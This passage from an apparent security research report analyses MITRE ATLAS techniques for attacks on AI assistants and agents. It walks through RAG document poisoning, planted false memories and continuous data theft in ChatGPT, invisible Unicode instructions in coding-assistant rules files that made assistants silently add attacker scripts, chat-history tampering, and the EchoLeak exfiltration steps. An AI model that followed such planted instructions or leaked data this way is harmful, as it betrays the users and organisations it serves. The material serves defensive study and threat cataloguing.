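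Limits on tools and displayed links can also stop hidden instructions later. A client that hid links to unknown sites would have prevented the key from leaking in the Slack attack, but it would not have corrected the bank details in the Copilot attack.

### How many planted documents does an attack need?

Both the Copilot and Slack attacks included a prompt injection, so they don't show how well false statements work alone. PoisonedRAG, a set of experiments first published in 2024, tested this on collections of millions of texts. The researchers chose questions and a wrong answer to each, then wrote texts designed to be retrieved for the chosen question and to make a model reading them give the wrong answer. With five planted texts per question, the attack succeeded 90 per cent of the time, according to SnailSploit's *Volume III*, a reference work on attacks against AI.

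If a system gives its model five passages, five planted texts can take all five places, so the model never sees the correct answer. A large collection offers little protection by itself, because a planted text competes only with passages close to the same question. A planted text should face more competition on subjects the collection covers in depth.

SnailSploit also summarises more recent work:

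- *CorruptRAG* needed only one poisoned text. This is a more demanding test, since the planted text may appear beside genuine passages that contradict it.
- *RAGPoison*, from the security company Snyk, used 274,944 poisoned vectors to redirect all queries. The other two attacks depend on guessing a question, but this one doesn't.
- A benchmark of 13 poisoning methods and seven defences found that current defences were not robust.

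RAGPoison should be easier to prevent than the other attacks. An attacker has to write a very large number of vectors to the database, so requiring a login would block the simplest route. SnailSploit notes that two widely used vector databases, Qdrant and ChromaDB, don't require a login by default. By contrast, an attacker using CorruptRAG needs to get only one document into the collection, perhaps by email.

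These figures come from a brief second-hand summary and don't measure how often an attack would succeed against Copilot or Slack AI, which may rank documents differently from a test system. The summary doesn't put the attacks on a common scale, so one text in CorruptRAG and five in PoisonedRAG are not directly comparable.

Still, the results support the idea that attackers do best with questions they can predict. The recreated Morris II worm also depended on matching requests. Payment details suit an attacker because someone in the finance department will almost certainly ask for them.

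### One behaviour or several?

The table shows where MITRE uses the five planting entries in the two case studies. The last column suggests a control for each entry, but these suggestions are not MITRE's advice.

| Entry | Tactic | Copilot | Slack AI | Where a control could go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather RAG-Indexed Targets (T0064) | Reconnaissance | yes | no | Little to control, since product documentation often lists the sources |
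| Retrieval Content Crafting (T0066) | Resource Development | yes | yes | None, because the attacker writes the text elsewhere |
| RAG Poisoning (T0070) | Persistence | yes | yes | Rules on who and what can add to the index |
| False RAG Entry Injection (T0071) | Defense Evasion | yes | no | Removal of the program's own labels and markers from documents |
| LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (T0067) | Defense Evasion | yes | no | A source list that the program compiles from what it retrieved |

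Writing content (T0066) and placing it (T0070) are usually two steps of one behaviour, because text that nobody places has no effect, and an attacker who places a false document has normally written it first. But a dishonest supplier, for example, could poison the index without writing anything new by putting a genuine but outdated price list back into Dana's shared folder.

T0071 is an optional disguise rather than a third stage of the same behaviour. The Slack attack worked without it, and attackers who use it do so while writing the text, before placing it. MITRE could have made it a sub-technique of RAG Poisoning, whose description already mentions false entries among the things an adversary may insert.

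Zenity Labs argues that dividing an attack into steps shows which controls each step needs. That holds for T0070, T0071 and T0067, which suggest controls at three points in the program. A program can remove forged labels without judging whether a document is honest. It can also list the passages it actually retrieved, although this won't show which of them the model relied on. The separate entry for writing content suggests no comparable control, because the victim can't see that step.

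D3FEND again doesn't help with such controls, because its pages for MITRE's *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets*, *Retrieval Content Crafting* and *RAG Poisoning* list no artifacts.

The division is less useful for finding cases. One planted email can fall under both T0093 and T0070, and MITRE used both for Copilot. MITRE used neither for the Morris II worm, although the case study is called a "RAG-Based Attack".

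In the first release of 2026, MITRE added another overlapping entry, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* (T0099), with material from Zenity. It covers content placed where an agent's tool will retrieve it, and its definition is worded almost like that of T0070. The same release added T0098, a counterpart to T0082 for credentials that an agent collects through its tools.

An index is hard to distinguish from a tool. In the payment attack, Copilot searched the index by calling a function, so Zenity's email seems to fit both T0070 and T0099. The distinction still matters for some controls, because a tool that opens a live folder or web page may never add the text to an index where a company could check it first. A defender who wants to find every recorded attack that used a planted document has to search for T0070, T0093 and T0099, and then read the cases that mention none of them.

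## How does ATLAS describe tampering with an agent's memory, thread and configuration?

A planted document affects an assistant only when a question retrieves it. Text in an assistant's memory, in a running conversation or in a settings file can reach the model far more often, sometimes with every message. ATLAS covers these places in two techniques, AI Agent Context Poisoning (T0080) and Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081). Two related entries cover stealing passwords from an agent's settings and editing the chat history to hide an attack. MITRE gives these details in version 5.1.0:

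| Entry | What the adversary does | Tactic | Maturity | Mitigations linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Context Poisoning (T0080) | Alters the context so that the agent's behaviour changes lastingly | Persistence | demonstrated | 1 |
| Memory (T0080.000) | Plants a note that later conversations will use | Persistence | demonstrated | 1 |
| Thread (T0080.001) | Plants instructions that last for one conversation | Persistence | demonstrated | 0 |
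| Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081) | Changes the files that set up one or more agents | Persistence | demonstrated | 0 |
| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (T0083) | Reads keys and passwords from those files | Credential Access | feasible | 0 |
| Manipulate User LLM Chat History (T0092) | Edits or deletes messages to hide an attack | Defense Evasion | demonstrated | 0 |

### How planted text gets into memory

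In ChatGPT, the model saves a memory by calling a tool. Other agents process each session after it ends and extract notes automatically. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, describes this second design with two equations:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

M_t is the agent's memory after session t, which starts out empty. τ_t is the record of the session, including the results of the agent's tools, and U is whatever process turns that record into notes. When the user makes a new request x_t, the retrieval process ρ searches the notes from earlier sessions and returns the relevant ones, c_t.

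The attacker in this benchmark alters only a tool result in one session, such as the text of a web page the agent reads, and doesn't touch the system prompt, the user's requests or the memory software. Since the tool result is part of τ_t, U may turn it into a note, and ρ may return the note weeks later. The agent's behaviour in that later session is also recorded, so the effects can build up.

MITRE writes that an adversary manipulates memory to "persist changes to the LLM". The wording is loose, because the attack changes the text that the program gives the model, not the model itself. Deleting the manipulated memory therefore undoes the change without retraining.

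### False memories and continuous theft in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and released it widely that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a post on attacking the feature, Johann Rehberger tried to plant memories through a connected cloud document, an uploaded image and a web page. MITRE's case study follows the document:

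1. Rehberger wrote a prompt asking ChatGPT to save a list of incorrect facts.
2. He hid it in the header of a Google Doc, in tiny text the colour of the background, and shared the document with the victim.
3. The victim mentioned something in the document, which brought its text into the context.
4. ChatGPT saved the false facts and used them in later conversations.

The chat window showed a notice that ChatGPT had updated its memory, but nobody had to approve the change. The document could cause the same memory change for anyone else who used it with ChatGPT.

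MITRE dates the exercise February 2024, probably because OpenAI introduced the feature then. Rehberger reported the attack in May. OpenAI closed his report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern.

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a more damaging version that Rehberger sent OpenAI in June. In this version, the planted memory contained an instruction to use the image trick in ChatGPT's replies, and the image could be invisible. After one visit to a malicious website, the ChatGPT application for macOS sent Rehberger's server everything the user typed and every answer ChatGPT gave, including in new conversations.

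OpenAI started to block the image trick in December 2023 with url_safe, a check for whether an address is safe to display. The check ran in the application, and at first only the web version had it. The macOS and Android applications came out in 2024 without it. OpenAI fixed the macOS application in September 2024.

The fix made it harder to send data out of ChatGPT, but Rehberger wrote that a website could still make ChatGPT save arbitrary memories, and that url_safe still let some information through. *ZombieAgent*, from the security company Radware, describes a later attack that also wrote to memory. The researchers put instructions in a file, and when the victim shared it with ChatGPT, the instructions were saved to memory. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task, leaking data, before it answered any question.

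Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger used a document and a delayed instruction to target Gemini's saved memories. He had earlier used the same method to attack Gemini's file search.

MITRE's case study covers only the false facts, and its last step is that ChatGPT may mislead the victim. The continuous theft is stronger evidence for the entry, but version 5.1.0 has no case study on it.

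### Hidden instructions in rules files

T0081 covers changes to an agent's system prompt, knowledge sources and tool settings. MITRE stresses that such a change persists beyond any single agent and affects every agent that shares the configuration file. Its example is an attack by Pillar Security on coding assistants, reported in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025).

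Programmers write rules files to tell a coding assistant which standards to follow, and often copy them from public collections. Pillar's researchers made one that seemed to contain only a line about good HTML practice, but it also held instructions in invisible Unicode characters, which the model could read. They then asked Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, for a simple web page. Following the hidden instructions, the assistant added a script from a site under the attacker's control and didn't mention it in its reply. The researchers repeated the attack on GitHub Copilot.

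The file affects everyone on a team who generates code in that project, and it often remains when someone copies the project to start a new one. The hidden characters also didn't show on GitHub's page for reviewing proposed changes. But the added script was ordinary visible text in the generated page's code, so a programmer who read that code could have found it. The attack relies on people skimming code from an assistant, or accepting a script that looks like a security measure.

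Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and it kept to this position after Pillar sent a fuller demonstration. GitHub also answered that users must review what Copilot suggests, but on 1 May it began to show a warning on github.com when a file contains hidden Unicode text. The warning does not cover harmful rules written in plain English, and people who get the file elsewhere do not see it.

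Cursor's position has some merit, since installing a stranger's settings is risky with any software. But users can only take responsibility for that risk if they can see what they are installing, and here they couldn't.

T0083 concerns the same kind of file, but the adversary only reads it. Developers often store the key or password for a database or outside service in an agent's configuration, although safer storage exists. Someone who copies the key can use the service directly, bypassing any limits on the agent's tools. Repairing the agent won't help, so the owner has to cancel the key. The entry is close to Unsecured Credentials (T0055), which MITRE used when criminals found cloud keys on victims' systems.

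### AIKatz: editing the conversation from outside

*AIKatz* (Kupchik, 2025) describes how Lumia's researchers took login tokens from a computer they already controlled. The ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot desktop applications run on Chromium, the software Google's Chrome browser is built on. Chromium handles network traffic in a separate process, with few restrictions on who can read that process's memory. The memory contains the user's login token, which follows a fixed pattern, so a simple text search finds it.

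With the token, Kupchik could read the victim's conversations, delete them, or add messages. The applications load a conversation only once, so the victim does not see an added message until the application reloads. In Copilot, he added a prompt that made the assistant say the opposite of whatever the user asked for. He had to make the prompt sound businesslike because Copilot ended conversations it classified as off-topic.

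ChatGPT and Claude were harder. Each new message in these services carries the identifier of the message before it. The victim's application didn't know about the added message, so the victim's next message attached itself to the older one and the added text dropped out of the conversation. Kupchik got round this by using memory:

1. He replaced the victim's latest message with a prompt beginning "Please remember", and the assistant saved a note.
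2. He replaced that prompt with the victim's original message.
3. The conversation looked as it had before, but the note remained.

The only visible trace was a small control for switching between versions of the message. T0092 covers the second step. MITRE lists it under Defense Evasion, although the technique deceives the user rather than security software.

MITRE also ties AIKatz to the Thread sub-technique, reasoning that an added prompt would affect the rest of the conversation. Kupchik's account supports this only for Copilot. In ChatGPT and Claude, the victim's next message would remove the prompt, so he needed memory to make the effect last.

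All three companies dismissed the report, but Microsoft said it would look again if Lumia could show the attack crossing from one user to another. OpenAI called it a possible weakness in the design of Windows that Microsoft should handle. Lumia then found that Claude's application searched several folders for a missing Intel graphics file. Another user with access to one of those folders could put a malicious file there, and the application would load it. Intel already had a report of this from December 2023 but had no date for a fix. Kupchik published a script that stops other programs from reading the applications' working memory. Lumia Security's *The Space Race* returns to the method for Google's Antigravity, a coding application.

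Kupchik writes that MITRE based several of its October 2025 entries on Lumia's report, including T0092 and the Lateral Movement tactic.

### Persistence without malware

MITRE defines Persistence as keeping a foothold across restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions. A planted memory meets this definition because it is part of the user's account with the provider and survives a new password or even a new computer. But the adversary may have no access left. After Rehberger planted false facts, ChatGPT repeated them without further action from him. The spyware version was closer to a normal foothold, since it kept sending him data, and he noted that the same channel could deliver new instructions.

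The definition gives poisoned training data and manipulated models as typical traces, but the attacks described here left only text. The table compares these attacks with ordinary malware, a comparison that does not come from MITRE.

| Form | What stays behind | Who can see it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary malware | A program, usually with a setting that restarts it | Security software and administrators | Delete both, or reinstall the system |
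| Memory | A short note in the user's account | The user, in the memory settings | Delete the note and the document that planted it |
| Thread | A message in the conversation | Anyone in the thread, once their application has loaded it | Delete or abandon the conversation |
| Configuration | Lines in a text file | Anyone who opens the file, unless the characters are invisible | Restore a clean version in every copy |

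A user can delete a false note from an assistant's memory in seconds, but finding it is hard. A false note about a supplier looks like a true one, and antivirus software has no basis for flagging either. If the user deletes the note but keeps the document it came from, the assistant may save the note again the next time it reads the document. Rehberger advises users to review the assistant's saved memories regularly. They can also turn memory off or use temporary chats, which don't use it.

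### How often does memory poisoning work?

The demonstrations show that an attack is possible, and several papers from 2026 try to measure how often it succeeds. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) separates three stages. The agent must write the attacker's information into memory, retrieve it for a later request, and then change its behaviour because of it. The overall rate is the product of the three:

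P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

So an attack can often succeed at one stage and still rarely succeed overall. If an agent saves a planted note in 96 per cent of attempts but retrieves it in only 15 per cent of those cases, the note can mislead the agent in at most about 14 per cent of attempts.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured all three stages together. Its results depend heavily on whether the user's later request is close to the subject of the planted note:

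| What the planted note tries to change | Success, related request | Success, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| How the model answers | 41.0 to 73.9% | 0.0 to 1.0% |
| What the agent does with its tools | 3.0 to 66.0% | 0.0 to 5.0% |

Retrieval explains much of the gap. In the tests on agent actions, the system returned the planted note for 94 to 98 per cent of related requests but only 13 to 18 per cent of unrelated ones. As with planted documents, the attack works better when the attacker can predict the requests. A product that puts every memory into every conversation would lose this protection, because the note would also be present for unrelated requests.

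The same paper tested the first stage on commercial assistants. ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi K2.6 in 22 of 25. The samples are small and measure only whether the memory was saved, but they suggest that the weakness Rehberger reported in 2024 was still common in 2026.

Other experiments used agents that the researchers set up themselves. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) sorted attacks into six classes and found an average success rate of 50.46 per cent across two agents. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that read and wrote memories more readily, which suggests making agents more selective as a defence. But an attack called *MemPoison* (2026) succeeded up to 95 per cent of the time against agents that already choose what to store.

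An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *MemPoison* (2026), tested ten undefended agents. They completed 91 to 97 per cent of tasks correctly with clean memory, but with poisoned memory they gave the attacker's intended answer in 55 to 67 per cent of cases. Text from other agents or from tools did more harm than text from the user. MITRE's description of the Memory entry instead emphasises memory that the user controls through normal conversation.

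MINJA, an older attack, plants records in an agent's memory using only ordinary-looking queries, without direct access to the memory store. Its creators claimed that the agent saved the planted records more than 95 per cent of the time and that the attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that they tested it mostly under idealized conditions.

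These figures come from different agents, attacks and definitions of success, so they can't be ranked against each other. They also provide little evidence about Memory Hardening (M0031), the one mitigation that MITRE links to T0080. It combines outside approval of new memories, checks on retrieved ones, and monitoring. The evidence on simpler defences is discouraging. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* found that existing defences against prompt injection gave incomplete protection. The MINJA paper reported that filters and memory cleaning failed because the planted text looked plausible and harmless. Outside approval seems the most promising part of M0031, since it doesn't depend on recognising an attack, but the person approving must know whether the memory is true.

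### Where the entries are vague

The boundary between thread poisoning and ordinary prompt injection is unclear. MITRE defines Thread as introducing instructions that change behaviour for the rest of a conversation. Any injected text that stays in the context can do this, so nearly every injection in a long chat could count. MITRE applies the label more narrowly. Its case study on the delayed instruction in the Gemini email, for example, has no Thread step.

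The word "session" causes part of the trouble. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* treats the current session or context window as short-term memory and considers long-term memory the main target of poisoning. On that view, an attack on a single conversation is hardly memory poisoning. MITRE says a thread may continue over multiple sessions, as when someone reopens a chat the next day. A workable rule would be to use Thread only when the planted text affects a later visit or another person.

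The entry is most useful for the second case. MITRE's example is an agent in a Slack channel, where one member's message can change how the agent treats everyone else. Unlike in a private chat, the victims of the injection may never have seen the message. AIKatz is not evidence of this, because Lumia attacked one user's conversations at a time.

The Memory entry doesn't distinguish between a model that calls a tool to save a note and a program that extracts notes automatically. The difference matters to a defender because a program can ask the user to confirm a tool call, but automatic extraction may involve no such call, so the defender has to check the extracted notes.

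T0081 doesn't specify who has to make the change. MITRE describes adversaries modifying configuration files on a system, but in Pillar's attack the programmers installed the poisoned file themselves. MITRE's mitigation Verify AI Artifacts (M0014), which compares a file's checksum with a known value, seems suited to T0081, though MITRE doesn't link the two. It would detect an intruder's changes to an approved file, but not Pillar's attack if the team had approved the poisoned version.

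T0081's mention of tool settings also overlaps with a later entry, *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* (T0110), which covers altering a tool that an agent already uses, including its description. T0081 applies if an adversary edits the agent's own file so that it connects to a malicious server. If they instead alter the tool on a server the agent already connects to, only T0110 applies. The agent's file doesn't change in that case, so a defender who checks only the agent's files would find nothing wrong.

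## How long after the first published exploit did each entry appear?

MITRE usually added an entry more than a year after researchers first showed the attack on a real product. For ten entries on tools, retrieved documents, memory and configuration, the median lag is about 15 months, and the lags range from 103 to 726 days. These figures depend on which exploit counts as the first, which entries go into the sample and whether MITRE's dates are right.

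### Counting the days

The lag is the number of days between two dates:

lag = created date of the entry − date of the first public demonstration on a deployed product

A deployed product is one that people outside the research team were already using, such as ChatGPT or Slack AI. The Morris II worm doesn't count because its creators attacked an assistant they had set up themselves. The entry on self-replicating prompts appeared 372 days after their paper of 5 March 2024. The count starts when researchers publish a demonstration, not when they tell the vendor. For Slack AI, it starts on 20 August 2024, when PromptArmor published its findings, six days after telling Slack.

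MITRE gives each case study an incident date and marks it as accurate to the day, the month or the year. Most of the starting dates below are MITRE's. Where MITRE gives only a month, the count starts on the 15th, so it can be off by up to 16 days.

MITRE gives only a year for the Bing Chat attack of 2023 and for Lumia's AIKatz, so the exact lag can't be calculated for either. MITRE created the indirect injection entry on 25 October 2023. The ChatGPT plugin attack of May 2023 also used an indirect injection, so the entry appeared at least 147 days after the first demonstration in ATLAS, and at most 297 days after it if the Bing Chat attack came first. No lag can be calculated for LLM Jailbreak (T0054), because MITRE doesn't identify a first jailbreak.

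Two attacks need a different starting date from the one MITRE gives. MITRE dates the Bard attack 23 November 2023, but Embrace the Red published a post about it on 3 November. MITRE dates the ChatGPT memory attack February 2024, but Rehberger reported it to OpenAI in May and is unlikely to have published it three months earlier, so that count starts in May.

RAG Poisoning (T0070) shows the calculation in full. MITRE uses the technique in two case studies, on Microsoft 365 Copilot (8 August 2024) and Slack AI (20 August 2024). The Copilot attack is earlier, and a news article that MITRE links to has the same date in its web address. MITRE created the entry on 12 March 2025. There were 23 days left in August, 181 days from September to the end of February, and 12 days in March:

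23 + 181 + 12 = 216 days

Counting from the Slack attack gives 204 days.

### The lag for ten entries

| Entry | First demonstration | Date | Created | Release | Lag (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0053) | ChatGPT plugins | May 2023 | 25 Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 163 |
| RAG Poisoning (T0070) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 8 Aug 2024 | 12 Mar 2025 | Mar 2025 | 216 |
| LLM Response Rendering (T0077) | ChatGPT plugins | May 2023 | 15 Apr 2025 | Apr 2025 | 701 |
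| Memory (T0080.000) | ChatGPT memory | May 2024 | 30 Sep 2025 | Sep 2025 | 503 |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081) | Cursor and GitHub Copilot | 18 Mar 2025 | 30 Sep 2025 | Sep 2025 | 196 |
| RAG Credential Harvesting (T0082) | Slack AI | 20 Aug 2024 | 30 Sep 2025 | Sep 2025 | 406 |
| AI Agent Tools (T0085.001) | Google Gemini | Feb 2024 | 30 Sep 2025 | Sep 2025 | 593 |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0086) | Jira Service Management | 19 Jun 2025 | 30 Sep 2025 | Sep 2025 | 103 |
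| Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (T0093) | Google Bard | 3 Nov 2023 | 29 Oct 2025 | Nov 2025 | 726 |
| Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (T0094) | Google Gemini | Feb 2024 | 4 Nov 2025 | Nov 2025 | 628 |

The release months up to September 2025 come from the list of updates on MITRE's website. The November date comes from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the vendor Vectra AI, and is consistent with the data file, in which MITRE last edited T0093 on 6 November. But Vectra AI dates the September release to October. Measuring each lag to the release instead of the created date would lengthen it by about a month at most.

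The lags, from shortest to longest, are 103, 163, 196, 216, 406, 503, 593, 628, 701 and 726 days. The median is about 455 days. If the ChatGPT memory attack had become public in February 2024, as MITRE's date implies, the median would be about 500 days.

The choice of entries matters more. Zenity's attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot is also the first case for five other techniques that MITRE created on the same day as RAG Poisoning, including False RAG Entry Injection (T0071). Adding these five, each with a lag of 216 days, lowers the median to 216 days, about seven months, though they all rest on one exercise. The ten entries in the table overlap less, but they rest on only eight exercises, and MITRE created five of the entries on a single day.

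The lag also differs by contributor. Six of the ten entries were first demonstrated on Embrace the Red, and their median lag is about 20 months. The other four come from attacks by security companies and have a median lag of about seven months. Companies may have been quicker to bring their findings to MITRE, and Zenity delivered its attack already divided into techniques. But Rehberger's attacks date from 2023 and the first half of 2024, earlier than the companies' attacks, so his could have longer lags. MITRE knew about his plugin attack by November 2023, when it featured the attack in its announcement, but it didn't create a technique for the image trick in that attack until April 2025.

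### Errors in the dates

Some of MITRE's dates are wrong by enough to completely change a lag. The clearest case is Reverse Shell (T0072) and Container Registry (T0010.004), which MITRE dates to 11 April 2024. Its data file lists them between entries created on 9 and 14 April 2025, so the year is almost certainly a typo for 2025.

The error affects the lag for Container Registry, which covers replacing a company's stored software with a tampered copy. In its case study, the security company Trend Micro found thousands of exposed registries, many of which strangers could modify. MITRE dates this exercise 26 September 2023. The lag is 198 days using the printed created date and 563 days using the corrected year.

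MITRE has also dated some entries later than it published them. Its file dates two sub-techniques, Domains and Physical Countermeasures, 12 March 2025, but both were already in the 25 November 2024 version of MISP's *MITRE ATLAS Attack Pattern*, a copy of the catalogue in an open-source project for sharing threat data. MITRE's dates for them are therefore at least 107 days too late.

This makes it more likely that MITRE also redated the two entries on hallucinated software packages, which it announced on 30 September 2024 but which have the same March date in the file. MITRE dates the hallucinated-package exercise to June 2024. The lag is three to four months measured to the announcement, but more than eight months measured to the date in the file.

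The Triggered variant of prompt injection has a smaller error of the same kind. The data file dates it 4 November 2025, but MITRE's notes for the September 2025 release already list it, and a copy of those notes dates from 22 October.

The starting dates can be wrong too. One case study describes researchers who bought expired web domains that large training datasets still pointed to, which would have let them replace some of the data. MITRE dates the case 6 June 2024, but the paper it cites has a preprint number from February 2023. Erode Dataset Integrity (T0059) appeared 279 days after MITRE's date but more than two years after the paper.

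A created date that is too late makes a lag look longer than it was, while a wrong year or a late incident date can make it look much shorter. The created dates of the ten entries in the table run in the same order as the entry numbers, which makes a wrong year unlikely but doesn't rule out the kind of redating that MISP's copy reveals. Dates in later files may also be unreliable. MITRE's version 2026.07 gives 27 May 2026 as the date of its last change, although the version number points to a release in July.

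### Had an older entry already covered the attack?

A new attack often fits an existing entry. Embrace the Red published its attack on Bard on 3 November 2023, nine days after the created date of the entry on indirect injection (T0051.001). That entry covered text that a model takes in from outside, such as the attacker's shared Google Doc. In October 2025, MITRE added T0093, which covers planting prompts in a system the victim already uses. Whether MITRE was slightly early or almost two years late depends on which entry is counted.

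The same problem affects most of the table, because every listed attack published after October 2023 included an injection through outside content. ATLAS therefore already described part of each attack on the day it became public. If any matching entry counts, eight of the ten lags are zero, and the median is also zero.

In February, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. MITRE described the attack patterns using existing ATLAS tactics and techniques, then looked for the techniques that adversaries rely on most. A catalogue with well-chosen general entries can therefore be useful for a new product immediately.

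Counting any matching entry is too generous, however. A security team that read only the entry on indirect injection in 2024 would have learned that a document can carry instructions, but not to check whether those instructions had entered the assistant's memory, or to keep a tool restriction in place for more than one turn. The false bank details in the Copilot attack didn't need to be an instruction at all. The table uses the specific entry as the end point because it is better for planning tests and defences, though the general entry may be enough for labelling past incidents.

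The delay for the image trick depends on which entry is counted. LLM Data Leakage (T0057), created in October 2023, covers getting a model to reveal sensitive information, as the plugin attack did. It appeared about five months after the exploit was published, and LLM Response Rendering appeared 23 months after. The newer entry explains that the user's own application sends the data, which shows defenders where to block it.

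### Which exploit came first?

The choice of first exploit is also debatable. In the Bard attack, the assistant retrieved a planted document when the user asked a question. MITRE doesn't list RAG Poisoning in that case study, but the attack closely resembles it. If the Bard attack counts as the first exploit, the lag for RAG Poisoning rises from 216 to 495 days.

The lag for AI Agent Tools (T0085.001), the entry on collecting data through an agent's tools, changes even more under a stricter reading. MITRE uses the entry for the Gemini attack of February 2024, in which the assistant fetched a private document and displayed it in the victim's own chat, but the attacker never received the text. If the count starts instead from the first attack that gave the attacker data collected this way, the lag falls from 593 days to between 103 and 121. Among the ATLAS cases, that first attack is one of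 the two in June 2025, on Jira and on Zenity's Copilot Studio agent.

The lag for T0086, the entry on sending data out through a tool, is between 103 and 121 days. The exact figure is uncertain because MITRE dates the Copilot Studio exercise only to June, so it may have come up to 18 days before the Jira attack.

Each lag is measured from an exploit that MITRE chose to record. If someone showed the same attack earlier on a product that no case study mentions, the true lag is longer. The sample also leaves out attacks that had no entry by November 2025, which makes MITRE look faster than it was.

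### How did other catalogues compare?

Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix makes it possible to split one lag into two parts. Zenity attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot in August 2024, and Zenity Labs writes that it launched the matrix that October. MITRE created the corresponding ATLAS entries on 12 March 2025. Zenity gives no day for the launch, so each part has a range:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the public attack to the launch of Zenity's matrix | 54 to 84 |
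| From the launch to the ATLAS entries | 132 to 162 |
| Total | 216 |

Between 61 and 75 per cent of the delay therefore came after Zenity published its own matrix, assuming the matrix included the techniques at launch. Zenity updates it constantly and may have added some of them later, in which case MITRE's share of the delay was smaller.

MITRE's entries take some extra time because it has to fit each technique among existing ones and word it so that it applies to other products. A company describing its own attack has an easier job. Readers who followed Zenity's matrix directly got the material about five months earlier, but from a single vendor.

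OWASP is harder to compare because it revises its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications in editions, as the label LLM01:2025 shows. A date for each risk would mostly reflect when the edition came out. The first list dates from 2023, the same year as MITRE's first batch, and both organisations covered prompt injection and plugins early.

OWASP's categories are also much broader. OWASP lists the image trick as an example of prompt injection, while MITRE gives it a separate technique. Because OWASP can cover a new attack by adding an example to one of its ten risks, its lag looks short, as MITRE's does when any matching entry counts. OWASP's separate lists for agents have the same problem. Zenity's matrix is the fairer comparison because it was built on ATLAS and divides attacks at a similar level of detail.

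### Did the lag get shorter?

The lag was 726 days for the Bard attack of November 2023, 406 days for the Slack attack of August 2024, and 103 days for the Jira attack of June 2025. Most of this decline occurs because the data stops at version 5.1.0, whose newest technique has a created date of 5 November 2025. An attack from June 2025 could not have a lag of two years in that file, however slowly MITRE worked. The last column below gives the longest lag each attack could have had.

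| First demonstration | Lag (days) | Longest possible lag in the file |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins, May 2023 | 163 and 701 | 905 |
| Google Bard, November 2023 | 726 | 733 |
| Google Gemini, February 2024 | 593 and 628 | 629 |
| ChatGPT memory, May 2024 | 503 | 539 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, August 2024 | 216 | 454 |
| Slack AI, August 2024 | 406 | 442 |
| Cursor and GitHub Copilot, March 2025 | 196 | 232 |
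| Jira Service Management, June 2025 | 103 | 139 |

Seven of the ten lags are within 36 days of the longest possible lag because MITRE added so many of the entries between September and November 2025. The lags trend downward mostly because later attacks happened closer to those months.

Sorting the entries by the date they appeared reverses the trend. The one entry from 2023 has a lag of 163 days, and the two from spring 2025 have lags of 216 and 701 days. The median for the five from September 2025 is 406 days, and the two from October and November 2025 have lags of 726 and 628 days. MITRE was clearing a backlog of old attacks at the end of the period, and each one added a long lag, so the lags would have looked shorter if it had ignored the backlog.

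A fair test would count how many of the attacks published in each half-year had an entry within, say, 180 days. Only two entries in the table meet that limit, T0053 for a 2023 attack and T0086 for a 2025 attack. The test would need a full list of published attacks, including those MITRE never recorded, which ATLAS can't supply.

Two pieces of evidence avoid the problem, though neither is strong. One is a pair of Zenity exercises that reached ATLAS by the same route. The techniques from the August 2024 attack took 216 days to appear. Those for discovering an agent's configuration, first shown in the June 2025 Copilot Studio exercise, took 92 to 121 days, roughly half as long. But MITRE adapted the later batch from Zenity's matrix for agents, and work on some of those techniques may have started before the exercise.

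The other is the frequency of updates, which limits how soon an entry can appear. MITRE's website lists three updates in 2024, with a seven-month gap between March and October. It lists five in 2025 up to October, and version 5.1.0 followed in November. MITRE had reached version 5.4.0 by February 2026, according to Vectra AI, so it seems to have continued to release about one a month. An update may not add any techniques, and a new technique may describe an old attack. But an attack published in the spring of 2024 could not have appeared in ATLAS until October, while by the end of 2025 updates were only weeks apart.

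## Which attacks published by the end of 2025 had no entry, and have later releases covered them?

Lags can be calculated only for attacks that MITRE eventually described, so they leave out any it missed. Seven attacks published between April and September 2025 give a rough idea of the gaps. None has a case study in version 5.1.0, which MITRE last edited in November 2025. All seven attracted a lot of attention, so MITRE may have been even more likely to miss less famous attacks.

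An attack counts as fully covered here if every step it depended on has a technique entry whose description fits, even if ATLAS has no case study of the attack. A missing case study does less harm than a missing technique. A security team can still label every step and look up the advice attached to each label, though it has no example of how the steps fit together. If a technique is missing, one step has no label, and a team that plans its tests from ATLAS may never try it.

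### Attacks that the existing techniques described

Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in June 2025. It stole data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click from the victim:

1. The attacker emailed an employee. The instructions read as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned an AI system, which got them past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a work question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential files. A long email that touched on many subjects improved the odds of this.
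3. Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image. It normally removed outside links from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
4. The browser loaded the image. Its Content Security Policy allowed only approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that fetched outside images on request, and it passed the address on to the attacker.

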